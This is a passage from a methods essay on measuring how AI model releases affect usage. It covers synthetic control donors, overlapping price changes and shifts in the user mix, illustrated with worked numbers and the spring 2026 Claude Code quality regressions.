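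*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces this preliminary study with one that runs to December 2025 and adds data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It again finds that new Sonnet models mostly took demand from older Sonnet models, and that xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, like Gemini 2.0 Flash, succeeded without any immediate sign of substitution. These results imply that the previous model in the same family is a poor donor for a synthetic control and that other companies' models are better. Neither study covers subscription products such as Claude Code, whose users may switch for different reasons.

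Interference happens faster when customers already use several models, because they can move work between them without signing up for anything. Fradkin found that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code each sent large amounts of traffic to models from several companies. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but that most of these firms still sent more than 90% of their traffic to a single model. Both findings can hold because an app combines the choices of many users. A donor series of firms committed to one model should therefore be safer than one of traffic from a popular coding app.

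### Allowing for interference

The usual remedy is to drop donors that the release might have affected. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes the trade-off between discarding good comparisons and leaving contaminated ones in the pool. The donors most likely to be affected tend to be the most similar to the affected series. In the constructed example, dropping Q leaves only P, which is 20 too low every week.

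*A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require the analyst to know which donors the event affected. It first uses data from before the event to estimate how strongly each series responds to shared forces, such as market growth. It then finds the pattern of change after the event that fits most series, and treats the rest as outliers. Suppose seven donors share the agent's trend and holiday. From weeks 1–8 to weeks 9–12, six of them fall by 1.5 on average and the seventh, Q, falls by 7.5, while the agent gains 13.5. Subtracting the average change of all seven donors gives an effect of about 15.9. A method based on the majority uses −1.5 as the normal change, so it estimates an effect of 15 on the agent and −6 on Q.

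He et al. applied the method to the relocation of the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and found a significant effect on conflict in Jordan. Their version for a small number of series needs a long period after the event, and the event must leave a clear majority of the series unaffected. With ten series and two shared forces, at least seven must be unaffected. A release that takes users from most of its rivals would break this condition. A donor's own release would also look like an outlier. This protects the main estimate, but the method would wrongly label the donor's gain as interference.

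### Donors with events of their own

Donors should not have had a similar event during the study. The California study excluded states that had introduced large tobacco programs or substantially raised tobacco taxes. This rule is hard to follow for AI products because the leading models change quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had 20% of the market four months earlier, and that none of them had existed ten months earlier. Suppose P's maker releases a model in week 11 that adds 8 to P. The synthetic control rises by 4, and the estimated effect on the affected agent falls from 15 to 11 in the last two weeks, which again looks like fading novelty.

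A shared event can also affect the agent more than any donor. If office workers dominate the agent's users, it might lose 25 in the holiday instead of 15. The gap would then be 5 in weeks 11 and 12, even with the same perfect fit in the pre-period. In one simulated design in *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (2026), Iran's exposure to oil prices is 22.87 and the highest among the 19 donor countries is 16.56, so no weighted average of the donors can reproduce it. A pre-period that includes an earlier holiday can reveal a difference in exposure. Without one, the analyst has to choose donors whose users resemble the agent's, for example products with a similar share of corporate accounts.

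### Short histories and fast growth

When the pre-period is short, a close match is weak evidence that the synthetic control is a good comparison. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) gives an extreme example with only one observation before the event. The affected series has a true level of 1, every donor has a true level of 0, and all the series are noisy. With enough donors, some weighted average will match the affected series exactly, because the calculation gives more weight to donors that happened to be high that day. After the event, the donors return to their true level of 0, plus noise, so on average the estimated effect is too large by 1.

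Adding donors can increase the bias of a synthetic control. With thirty donors and eight weeks of data before the release, there are far more weights to adjust than weeks to match. Abadie explains that the possible bias grows with the noise in the data and the size of the donor pool, and shrinks as the pre-period gets longer, provided the fit is good.

Drift causes a similar problem over longer periods. If an agent's use drifts for reasons that don't affect the donors, the calculation may choose donors that happened to drift the same way, and there is no reason to expect the match to last. *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* (2026) calls this spurious donor matching. Removing the trend from every series first avoids it, but also removes any growth that the series really share.

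The limits on the weights prevent a close match when the affected product is larger or growing faster than all its donors. If the agent followed 150 + t, the best match would be Q alone, which is 30 too low, and the gap after the release would be 45. Subtracting each series' pre-period average from it solves this case, because all three series then look the same before the release and the gap is 15 again. Analysts can also use week-to-week changes, but this doubles the variance of the noise if the noise is independent between weeks.

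Growth by a constant percentage can bias a synthetic control, because the average of two exponential curves grows faster than a curve with the average growth rate. Suppose an agent's use doubles every month, from 100 to 200 before the release. One donor stays at 100 and the other quadruples every month, from 100 to 400. A weight of two thirds on the flat donor and one third on the fast one matches both months exactly. In the next month the synthetic control reaches 600, although the agent would have reached only 400 without the release. A release that raised use to 500 would appear to have lowered it by 100, and the error grows each month. Taking logarithms first solves the problem here, because equal weights then give the correct value of 400.

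*Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses* (Curth, Poon and colleagues, 2023) shows that taking logarithms doesn't solve every problem with data on how long patients survive. Turn duration is also a time until an event, with many short values and a few very long ones. Building synthetic users by averaging the log durations of several real users smooths out the long turns. With four equally weighted users and a standard deviation of 1 in the log durations, the synthetic users' mean would be about 31% too low after conversion back to minutes. An analyst can easily avoid this by first computing each product's average or 99.9th percentile from its own turns, then applying the weights to those figures.

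### Results that depend on the software

The original method also matches donors on other characteristics, such as a country's investment rate, and software packages differ in how much importance they assign to each. Pickett and colleagues tested the consequences on simulated data with a true effect of about 1.7 percentage points. They modeled the data on Alaska, which has paid its residents an annual dividend since 1982, and on the share of people in each US state who work part-time. The data covered 50 years before the event and 50 years after. They ran 1,000 simulations in each of eight scenarios, which differed in how closely Alaska resembled the other states and in the process that generated the outcomes.

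The standard synthetic control programs in R and Stata set importance weights differently by default. The R program searches for the weights that give the best fit before the event, whereas the Stata program takes them from a regression. In the scenarios where the choice mattered, Stata's default had the largest average errors. An extension called augmented synthetic control usually had the smallest.

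When characteristics are shares that add up to 100%, analysts usually leave one out because the others determine it. The choice of which one to leave out also affected the results, though it makes no difference to the predictions of an ordinary regression. Across the 60 ways to leave out one category from each of three sets of characteristics, the estimates varied by 5% to 55% of the outcome's standard deviation, depending on the scenario and program. An analyst who matched AI products on their task mix would have the same problem, because leaving out coding instead of writing could change the estimated effect of a release.

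The simulations also cast doubt on the habit of choosing the version with the lowest RMSPE. In one scenario, the rank correlation between pre-period error and bias was 0.449 for standard synthetic control and only 0.04 for a related method, where 1 would mean a better fit always came with less bias. Pickett and colleagues then ranked nine methods on each simulated dataset. The method with the best fit was most often the least biased, but its third most common rank was the most biased of the nine. Choosing the method with the second-best fit was safer. Including other characteristics usually helped, and when it hurt, the damage was small.

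These results come from one kind of data, and Pickett and colleagues don't claim they represent every setting. Agent data would probably be harder, since the simulated states had stable relationships and 50 observations before the event. When the researchers shortened the pre-period to 20 or 5 years, the link between fit and accuracy weakened for standard synthetic control. They recommend choosing donors and characteristics for theoretical reasons and reporting how the estimate varies across reasonable versions of the analysis.

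### Related methods

Difference-in-differences is the simplest method related to synthetic control. It allows for any constant difference in level between the groups, but it assumes that both would otherwise have moved in parallel. If the agent was already growing faster than its rivals, the estimate includes the extra growth.

Augmented synthetic control starts with the ordinary weights and corrects for the remaining mismatch. It fits a regression among the donors to estimate how differences before the event predict differences after it. Suppose the weighted average of the donors is 10 below an agent's series before the release, and donors that started 10 apart stayed 10 apart. The method raises the counterfactual by nearly 10, because a penalty limits the correction. It is most useful when the affected series lies slightly outside the donors' range. However, the correction is an extrapolation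 and can fit noise when the pre-period is short. Its advantage narrowed in the shorter simulations of Pickett and colleagues.

Synthetic difference-in-differences combines the two approaches. It chooses donor weights that match the trend but not necessarily the level, and gives more weight to the earlier periods that best resemble the later ones. It suits products that differ permanently in size but grow similarly. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) applies the method to monthly data on occupations and assumes that the effect began for every exposed occupation in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. The paper defends this date by arguing that the release changed expectations even among workers who didn't adopt ChatGPT at once. That argument is reasonable for hiring decisions but not for tool calls, because they depend on the exposure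 date.

Bayesian structural time series models forecast the metric from its own trend, its season and other series. Google researchers introduced this approach to causal questions in 2015 with a program called CausalImpact. The model uses the pre-period to estimate which series predict the metric, sets the influence of most others to near zero, and forecasts the weeks after the release with a range of uncertainty. It can work with few donors, and its weights don't have to be positive or add up to one, so it can follow a metric outside the donors' range. It suits a product with a long, regular history and two or three reliable comparisons.

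The program assumes that the release did not affect any of the predictor series, and it cannot check this. Weekly web searches for an agent's name would probably track its use very closely, so the model would rely on them. But a release also leads more people to search for the agent. If the extra searches raised the forecast by 9, the program would estimate a true effect of 15 as 6. Giving the program hundreds of candidate series increases the risk that it picks one like this. In simulations by Pickett and colleagues, the model had up to 713 candidate predictors and 50 observations, and a better fit in the pre-period sometimes came with more bias.

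### Which donors an analyst could use

No existing series is an ideal donor for a coding agent. The most plausible candidates have different weaknesses:

| Possible donor | What it shares with the agent | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model in the same family | Users, tasks and season | Its users move to the new model |
| Rival coding agent | Market growth and season | Its own releases, and customers who use both |
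| Customers who stay on the old model | Harness, season and often price | They may differ from those who switch |
| The same company's chat app | Publicity and outages | It may get the new model on the same day |
| Developer tools without AI | Working days and holidays | Little shared growth, and agents may change their use |

Customers who stay on the old model can serve as a comparison group because they use the same product. There are many of them, as *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found older and newer versions of models in use side by side. But those who stay often have stable, automated work, and the group's average changes as others leave. The comparison is better when someone other than the user chooses the model, such as an employer that approves new models only once a quarter, and better still when the developer assigns models at random in a staged rollout.

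Outsiders usually have to use rival agents and developer tools as comparison series. Rival agents are useful for short periods without major releases, and an analyst can combine several to limit the influence of any one. Developer tools mostly help account for holidays. They can also stop being independent of AI agents, as the acceleration in new software packages that Malo and colleagues found around 2025 suggests. Package counts would have been an acceptable donor in 2023, but using them in 2026 would probably understate the effect of a coding agent.

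The analyst should write down the rules for entering the donor pool before looking at the results. *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* sets six conditions for a country to join Iran's main donor pool, including no broad sanctions and no successful coup or revolution in 2010–13. For AI products, the conditions might be no major release or price change within eight weeks, at least six months of history, and few customers in common with the affected agent. Abadie adds that the weights depend only on data from before the event, so researchers can publish them in advance. A developer that knows its release date could fix its donors and weights the week before, so that it couldn't adjust them to suit the result.

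## Releases that coincide with price changes and product launches

In the constructed example, good donors remove the holiday's effect, but the remaining estimate of 15 combines the effects of the new model and the price cut, which began in the same week. Separating the two requires information from outside the metric's own series. This problem is common because companies often change prices, default settings and features when they release a new model.

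### Why one series gives only the sum

A segmented regression can include a term for each event:

Y_t = b0 + b1·t + m·M_t + p·P_t + h·H_t + e_t

M_t is 1 from the week of the release, P_t is 1 from the week of the price cut, and H_t is 1 in holiday weeks. In the example, M_t and P_t are both 0 in weeks 1 to 8 and both 1 in weeks 9 to 12. Because they are always equal, m·M_t + p·P_t equals (m + p)·M_t, and the data determine only the sum, m + p = 15. A model effect m of 10 and a price effect p of 5 fit perfectly, and so do 15 and 0, or 40 and −25.

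Statistical software can hide this problem. R's standard regression function drops whichever of the identical columns comes later in the formula, so the event listed first appears to have caused the whole 15. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits the 15 evenly between the two events regardless of their actual effects. Collecting more weeks of data doesn't help, because each new week adds the same value to both columns.

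### Events a few weeks apart

If the price cut comes somewhat later than the release, the regression has a unique answer, but often a very imprecise one. The variance of each estimate grows by this factor:

variance inflation = 1 ÷ (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the two columns. At r = 0.95 the factor is about 10, so the standard error is about 3.2 times as large.

Suppose an analyst has 80 weeks of data with no trend, a release at the start of week 41 and a price cut at the start of week 43. Even in an ordinary case like this, the indicators for the release and the price cut have a correlation of 0.95. Only weeks 41 and 42 combine the new model with the old price, so the estimated effect of the release is the average of those two weeks minus the average of the 40 weeks before. If weekly noise is independent with a standard deviation of about 3, the estimate's standard error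 is 2.2, compared with 0.7 if the price had never changed. Another year of data after the price cut wouldn't reduce the 2.2. Users are also most curious about the new model in those two weeks.

Leaving the price cut out of the regression brings the standard error back down, but the estimate for the release then includes most of the price cut's effect. If the true effects are 10 for the release and 5 for the price cut, the estimate for the release would be about 14.75.

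Health researchers have the same problem because governments often pass several related laws at once. Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021), in *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, examined 13 databases of social policies. For 65% of the policies, other policies in the same database explained more than 90% of the variation across places and times. In their simulations, this overlap multiplied the variance of the estimates by a median of 57, which makes standard errors about 7.5 times as large. These databases cover many countries, states or cities, whereas a single usage chart provides only one history to analyze.

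### Simulations with two policies

Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) measured the errors in common methods of estimating policy effects when policies overlap, in *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies*. They took real opioid death rates for the 50 US states from 1999 to 2016, picked 5 or 30 states at random, and added the effects of two invented policies, such as a 10% reduction in deaths from each. They repeated this 5,000 times for every combination of conditions.

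They tested two kinds of model. An autoregressive model predicts each state's death rate partly from its rate the year before. Two-way fixed effects, a form of difference-in-differences, gives every state and every year its own baseline. When the analysis left out one of the policies, the bias in the estimated effect of the other was:

| Time between the policies | Autoregressive | Two-way fixed effects |
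|---|---|---|
| 0–1 years | 82% | 90% |
| 3–4 years | about −7% | 45% |

A bias of 82% would turn a true effect of 10 into an estimate of about 18. In the constructed example, ignoring the price cut gives 15 instead of 10, a bias of 50%. The autoregressive model probably did better at longer gaps because it measures changes from one year to the next, and a policy that starts three years later doesn't affect the year the first one began.

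Including both policies in the autoregressive model cut its bias to less than 2%, even when the policies began within a year of each other, although the variance was larger. In these simulations, the states adopted the policies on different dates and in random order. When one policy always came first, the model overestimated its effect by 11% to 23% and underestimated the later policy's effect by 6% to 24%. This second result is more relevant to AI products, because a company that adjusts its default settings after each release always makes the changes in the same order.

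When the policies took three years to reach full strength and began within a year of each other, the variance was eight times as large as when their effects were immediate. Adding states that had only one of the policies reduced both bias and variance.

The simulations are simpler than reality because they assume that every state responds to a policy in the same way and that neither policy changes the other's effect. RAND's *Concurrent Policies Simulation Tool* lets anyone look up the results for different conditions. The researchers' code also accepts other outcome data, so a company could run the same test on its customers' weekly tool calls before relying on a regression to separate the effects of a release from those of a price cut.

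### Measuring the package

When policies always arrive together, Matthay and colleagues suggest estimating their combined effect. In the constructed example, the combined effect is 15, which is enough to plan computing capacity but not to judge whether to repeat the price cut.

Random assignment can't separate the effects of changes that people receive together. *Prevention Science and Health Equity* describes a study called Communities That Care, in which some randomly chosen communities got both a family program and a school program and others got neither. The researchers could measure the programs' combined effect on young people's drug use and delinquency, but not the effect of each program.

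### Customers who got only one of the changes

Suppose some companies have contracts that fix their price for the year. They get the new model but no price cut, and they make 10 more tool calls per user than they would have without it. Everyone else gets both changes and makes 15 more. The model's effect is then 10, and the price cut accounts for the other 5.

This calculation assumes that both groups respond to the model in the same way, but customers on fixed-price contracts are probably larger companies with steadier work. If the model alone would have added 13 for everyone else, the price cut added only 2, but the calculation would still give 5. The contract customers may also postpone big jobs until they can renew at the lower price, which would reduce their gain and make the price cut's effect look larger.

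*Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide to evaluating state policies, recommends plotting each group's outcomes before fitting a model, to see whether the groups are likely to respond differently. An earlier release with no price change would be a better check. If it raised use by about the same amount in both groups, the assumption that they respond alike is much more plausible.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it also raised the default reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, existing users who had never set an effort level moved to the new default automatically. Those who had chosen a level got the new model without the new default. Comparing the two groups could help separate the effects of the two changes, but people who change their settings tend to be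 more experienced, so a difference between the groups could come from their skill.

### Bounds from outside evidence

If no customer got only one of the changes, evidence from elsewhere can still narrow the range. Suppose an earlier price cut, with no release near it, suggests that a cut of this size adds between 2 and 8. Subtracting that from the combined rise of 15 puts the release's effect between 7 and 13. If the 15 has a margin of error of plus or minus 2, the range widens to between 5 and 15. Without an earlier price cut to go by, an analyst who assumes that lower prices don't reduce use can still say that the release added at most 15.

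The bounds are only as reliable as the outside evidence. For example, a price cut from a year ago may have reached people who cared more about cost than today's users do.

*Strengthening tobacco control research* mentions Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with the analyst's prior beliefs, as one approach for policies that overlap heavily. Suppose the analyst expects a price effect of 5, give or take 2, and has little idea about the model's effect, so uses 0, give or take 10. If the data establish that the two effects add up to 15, the analysis gives about 5.4 for the price cut and 9.6 for the model. An analyst who starts with 0, give or take 10, for both would get 7.5 for each. Because the data determine only the sum, the split depends on the prior beliefs, and the analyst should report both versions.

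### Outcomes that only one cause can change

Some metrics respond to one event and not the other. If a customer's system sends an agent the same repair request every night regardless of price, a new model can change the number of tool calls per run, but a lower price hardly can. A jump on the release date is then good evidence that the model acts differently, unless the customer spent the savings on a higher effort setting. The jump doesn't show how much of the overall gain of 15 came from the model, because people may use an agent quite differently than an automated job does.

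Anthropic changed the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, in Opus 4.7, and the same text now produces 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. If a customer's input tokens rise by 25% after the switch but the number of characters sent rises by only 5%, the tokenizer accounts for a factor of 1.25 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.19. This assumes that the customer is still sending similar kinds of text, because the ratio depends on the content.

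### Reversals

A company sometimes withdraws one change and keeps the other. If the price goes back up after ten weeks and tool calls per user fall by 5, the price cut accounted for 5 of the 15. A reversal also helps in a regression. In the 80-week series, a release and a price cut that begin together have a correlation of 1, so the regression can't separate their effects. If the company reverses the price cut after ten weeks, the correlation falls to 0.38 and the variance inflation factor is only 1.17.

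This assumes that the effect ends when the change is reversed. If people got used to the agent while it was cheap and 2 of the 5 extra tool calls remain, tool calls drop by only 3 after the reversal, and the analyst would attribute 12 to the model instead of 10.

Companies tend to undo a change when complaints are at their worst, so the timing of a reversal is rarely random. Some of those complaints may come from an ordinary run of bad weeks, in which case the metric would have improved without the reversal.

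### When effects multiply

So far, the two effects add. Suppose instead that they multiply, with the model raising use by 10% and the price cut raising it by 5%. Starting from 100, use rises to 100 × 1.10 × 1.05 = 115.5. The separate gains add up to 15, and the extra 0.5 exists only because both changes happened, so it can't be credited to either one alone. An analyst who counts the model's effect first would report 10 for the model and 5.5 for the price cut. One who counts the price cut first would report 5 for the price cut and 10.5 for the model. Logarithms solve this problem, as they do for seasonal patterns, but only if the effects multiply.

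The effects of a release and a price cut can interact strongly. Suppose the new model is too expensive for long jobs at the old price, and the old model can't do them at any price. The release alone would add 2 points and the price cut alone would add 1, but together they add 15. Customers on fixed-price contracts, who don't get the price cut, would gain 2 points, and everyone else would gain 15. Comparing the two groups would therefore attribute 13 points to the price cut. That is the correct effect of cutting the new model's price, but cutting the old model's price would add only 1 point.

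There's little evidence on how common such interactions are. In tobacco control, where governments have combined taxes with smoking bans for decades, *Strengthening tobacco control research* describes the evidence on interactions as very limited and mixed.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected Cowork and the company's toolkit for building agents, but not the API. Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's post, concluded that the complaints were justified but that the models were not to blame.

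On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the app sometimes seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude lost the reasons for its earlier choices and repeated itself. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more.

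Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the same day as the brevity instruction. It kept the list price at $5 per million input tokens, but the model's new tokenizer meant that text that used to cost $5 could cost up to $6.75. That day Anthropic also raised the default effort to a new level called xhigh, launched a code review command, and gave Max subscribers a mode in which Claude asks for permission less often.

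The start and end dates of the changes produce a useful pattern:

| Dates | Medium effort by default | Reasoning bug | Brevity instruction | Opus 4.7 available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| From 20 April | No | No | No | Yes |

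No two columns are identical, so a regression could in principle estimate all four effects, but the short windows and the calendar make this difficult in practice. Easter falls in the period when the first two problems overlapped, the bug was the only problem for three weekdays, and the four days of the brevity instruction include a weekend. Two of the problems made the six weeks before Opus 4.7 worse, so those weeks are a poor baseline for the new model. The best baseline is 10 to 15 April, which is only six days.

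### Which comparisons separated the causes

The comparison between products was the most informative. Claude Code and the API used the same models, so a fault in the models or in the servers that run them should have affected both. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API and its servers were working normally. The remaining possible causes were the parts of the harness that the affected products shared.

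Within Claude Code, the bug's one-hour threshold allows a sharper comparison. Sessions that paused for 65 minutes had the bug and sessions that paused for 55 minutes didn't, but the two groups are otherwise similar. This is a regression discontinuity with many sessions on each side of the threshold. The window around the threshold has to end before 75 minutes, because Anthropic's *Changelog* shows that on 26 March Claude Code also began suggesting that users returning after 75 minutes or more clear their conversation.

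Some users were much more exposed to the bug than others. Willison had 11 old sessions open when he wrote about it, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Someone who starts a new session for every task might never have encountered it.

Comparing versions of Claude Code on the same day also controls for the date. Version 2.1.101, which Anthropic released on 10 April, fixed the bug, so users who hadn't updated yet could serve as a comparison group. But the update contained other changes, including a fix for a fault that made large sessions lose their context when users resumed them, which could also make Claude seem forgetful. People who resume old sessions could have had both problems, so comparing the versions would measure both fixes together.

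The return to high effort on 7 April seems not to have reached all users at the same time. Anthropic gives that date for the reversal, but that day's *Changelog* entry lists only business plans, API-key users and customers of outside cloud services. If individual subscribers stayed on medium effort for longer, analysts could use them as a comparison group to measure the reversal's effect. In that case, an analyst who assumed that everyone switched on 7 April would underestimate the effect.

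The brevity instruction took effect the day Opus 4.7 was released, so a chart of Opus 4.7 users shows only their combined effect. However, people still using Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 got the instruction without the new model. Anthropic then removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and tested the results, a method called ablation. In one set of tests, the brevity instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the drop came from the instruction.

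The reversal on 20 April may have been incomplete. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), a Reddit user found brevity instructions still in place afterward, wrote a script to counteract them and saw better results. InfoQ treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is weak because the script targeted five different faults at once.

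### A convincing wrong answer

Before Anthropic published its findings, the most detailed outside analysis had blamed a different change. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) examined 6,852 Claude Code session files. Claude wrote the study from the user's logs, and InfoQ credits an audit with the same counts to Stella Laurenzo. The study found that Claude Code had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users in early March. The share of hidden reasoning rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58% on 8 March, the day of an independent report that quality had dropped, and reached 100% by 12 March.

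Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that this change affected only what users could see, not how much the model thought. The change also kept the reasoning out of the saved files, so an analysis of those files would find none. Cherny pointed instead to the lower default effort and to adaptive thinking, a feature introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February that lets the model decide how long to think.

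The logs themselves cast doubt on any explanation that starts in March. They show how many files Claude read for each edit it made, a rough measure of how carefully it checked the code:

| Week starting | Reads per edit |
|---|---|
| 2 February | 6.3 |
| 9 February | 5.2 |
| 16 February | 2.8 |
| 2 March | 2.5 |
| 16 March | 1.7 |
| 30 March | 1.6 |

Most of the decline came before March, so neither the hidden reasoning nor Anthropic's three harness changes can explain it. The timing fits Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking better, though the user's work may also have changed. One Hacker News commenter took a later reply from bcherny to mean that adaptive thinking sometimes allocated too little reasoning. Users who had already set effort to high would be the best group for testing this, because the change in the default didn't affect them.

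The same user was also running many more agents, with one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Requests to the model rose 80-fold between the two months, while the number of prompts the user typed barely changed. The study attributes a factor of 5 to 10 to the planned expansion and a factor of 10 to 15 to work wasted by a worse agent. Multiplied together, these give a 50- to 150-fold rise, which is consistent with the data, but a 40-fold expansion and a doubling from waste would also give 80. Because both changes happened in the same weeks, one user's logs can't separate their effects.

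### Why it took so long

Anthropic began investigating in early March and released the last fix on 20 April. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that was hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. An average also understates a problem that affects few sessions. If a bug lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points in a fifth of sessions, the overall rate falls by only 2 points.

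Many Anthropic staff used internal versions of Claude Code instead of the one customers had, and an experiment running only inside the company made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the app displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests. The company now plans to release risky changes gradually, which would also let analysts compare users who have a change with users who don't have it yet.

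The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that GitHub paused new sign-ups for several Copilot plans, and that Anthropic briefly tested removing Claude Code from its Pro plan for new subscribers. Either could have changed who was using Claude Code that spring.

Anthropic then reset usage limits for all subscribers on 23 April, three days after the last fix. If use rose that week, the cause could have been the fixes, the reset or continued interest in Opus 4.7. The reset did not apply to customers who pay by the token, so the change in their use is better evidence of the effects of the fixes and of interest in Opus 4.7.

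## Changes in the users, the tasks and the measuring instrument

A pause on new sign-ups, like GitHub's for Copilot, gradually lowers the share of newcomers among a product's users, and an advertising campaign raises it. Either can change a per-user average through a composition effect. The tasks people bring can also change, as can the reviewers, AI models and definitions used to turn raw logs into a metric. Segmented regression and synthetic control don't detect these changes by themselves, because they take each week's number as given.

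### An average that falls while every group rises

Suppose an agent's experienced users make 50 tool calls a week and its new users make 10. A new model then raises everyone's calls by 10%, in the same weeks that many new people sign up:

| | Share before | Calls before | Share after | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 80% | 50 | 50% | 55 |
| New users | 20% | 10 | 50% | 11 |
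| Average | | 42 | | 33 |

The average falls by 21%, although calls rise by 10% in both groups. Someone who saw only the average would probably conclude that the new model does less.

Demographers have the same problem with death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher overall rate than its neighbor even if its rate is lower at every age. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa proposed a way of splitting such differences into two parts, and demography textbooks still include it, according to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015). In its symmetric form, the Kitagawa decomposition is:

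within-group part = Σ (y₁ − y₀) × (s₀ + s₁) ÷ 2

mix part = Σ (s₁ − s₀) × (y₀ + y₁) ÷ 2

Here y is a group's average number of calls, s is its share of users, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after. In the example:

within-group part = 5 × 0.65 + 1 × 0.35 = +3.6

mix part = −0.3 × 52.5 + 0.3 × 10.5 = −12.6

The two parts add up to −9, which is the whole change in the average.

With the old shares, the within-group part would be 4.2, and with the old call rates, the mix part would be −12. The remaining −1.2 is an interaction that exists only because shares and call rates changed together. Assigning half of it to each part, as the symmetric formula does, is a choice. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job postings, reports the interaction separately in its main results and also gives the symmetric version.

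The choice of where to count the interaction between two factors matters more when both change a lot. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used browsing records to study households' visits to ChatGPT. Sessions per household tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. The spread of ChatGPT to more households accounted for 65.5% of the growth, more sessions in each household that used it for 14.9%, and the interaction of the two for 19.6%. Heavier use therefore explains between 15% and 35% of the growth, depending on how much of the interaction is assigned to it.

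The decomposition also depends on how the analyst groups the agent's users. If the groups were countries and every country had the same influx of new users, the mix part would be zero and the whole fall of 9 would look like a change in behavior. Calls would fall within each country because its mix of new and experienced users had changed too.

When the relevant trait is a number, such as months of experience, a regression can replace the groups. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) describes this method, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which fits a straight line to each population. If calls rise steeply in a user's first month and then level off, the line for a population of mostly new users will have a different slope from the line for mostly experienced users, and the method will show a change in behavior that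 didn't happen.

Even with the right groups, the within-group part isn't the model's effect, because a holiday or a price cut would change it too.

### Fixed cohorts and reweighting

A fixed cohort is a set of users that the analyst chooses before the release and follows afterward. Suppose an agent starts with 100 users, 80 experienced and 20 new, and 60 more new users arrive with the release. The original 100 users go from an average of 42 calls each to 46.2, which is the correct 10% rise.

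The cohort of original users can't be used to measure the release's effect on total use. Total calls rise from 4,200 to 5,280 a week, and the original users account for 420 of the extra 1,080 calls and newcomers for 660. The newcomers' calls are part of the release's effect if they came because of the new model, but not if an advertising campaign brought them in. Deciding between the two requires an estimate of how many sign-ups, as well as how many calls, there would have been without the release.

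Cohorts also lose members. Suppose the release changes nobody's behavior, but 15 of the 20 new users give up on the agent. The average for the remaining 85 is 47.6, which is 13% higher only because people left. Including only users who were active in both periods removes this false rise, but the result describes only the people who stayed. If the others left because they disliked the new model, the analysis leaves out the strongest negative reactions.

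The people who stay also become more experienced. A user's time on the product always equals the current date minus the sign-up date, so a regression can't separate the linear effects of all three. Comparing cohorts that joined in different months helps distinguish the effect of experience from that of a release. If experience causes a change, each cohort should show it after the same amount of time on the product, whereas a release that reaches everyone at once should affect all the cohorts in the same week.

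*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, treats parallel changes across sign-up cohorts as a sign that the change comes from users' behavior rather than from the mix of users. It also compares each person's first three active months with their last three. This keeps the people constant, but any difference still combines the effects of learning, new models and anything else that happened in between.

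To reweight, the analyst computes each group's average after the release and combines the averages using the old shares. Here that is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 11, which again gives 46.2. Reweighting doesn't require following individual users over time, so it works with anonymous data as long as the company records each user's group.

Reweighting assumes that new users after the release resemble new users before it. If publicity attracts curious people who make 6 calls a week, new users' average weekly calls will fall by 40%, from 10 to 6, even if no individual makes fewer calls. Reweighting also has no baseline for a new group, such as the first accountants to use a coding agent.

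### How much the users change in practice

Changes in who uses a product can be larger than changes in how people use it. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. They also sampled about 1,000 random conversations a day to measure the whole population.

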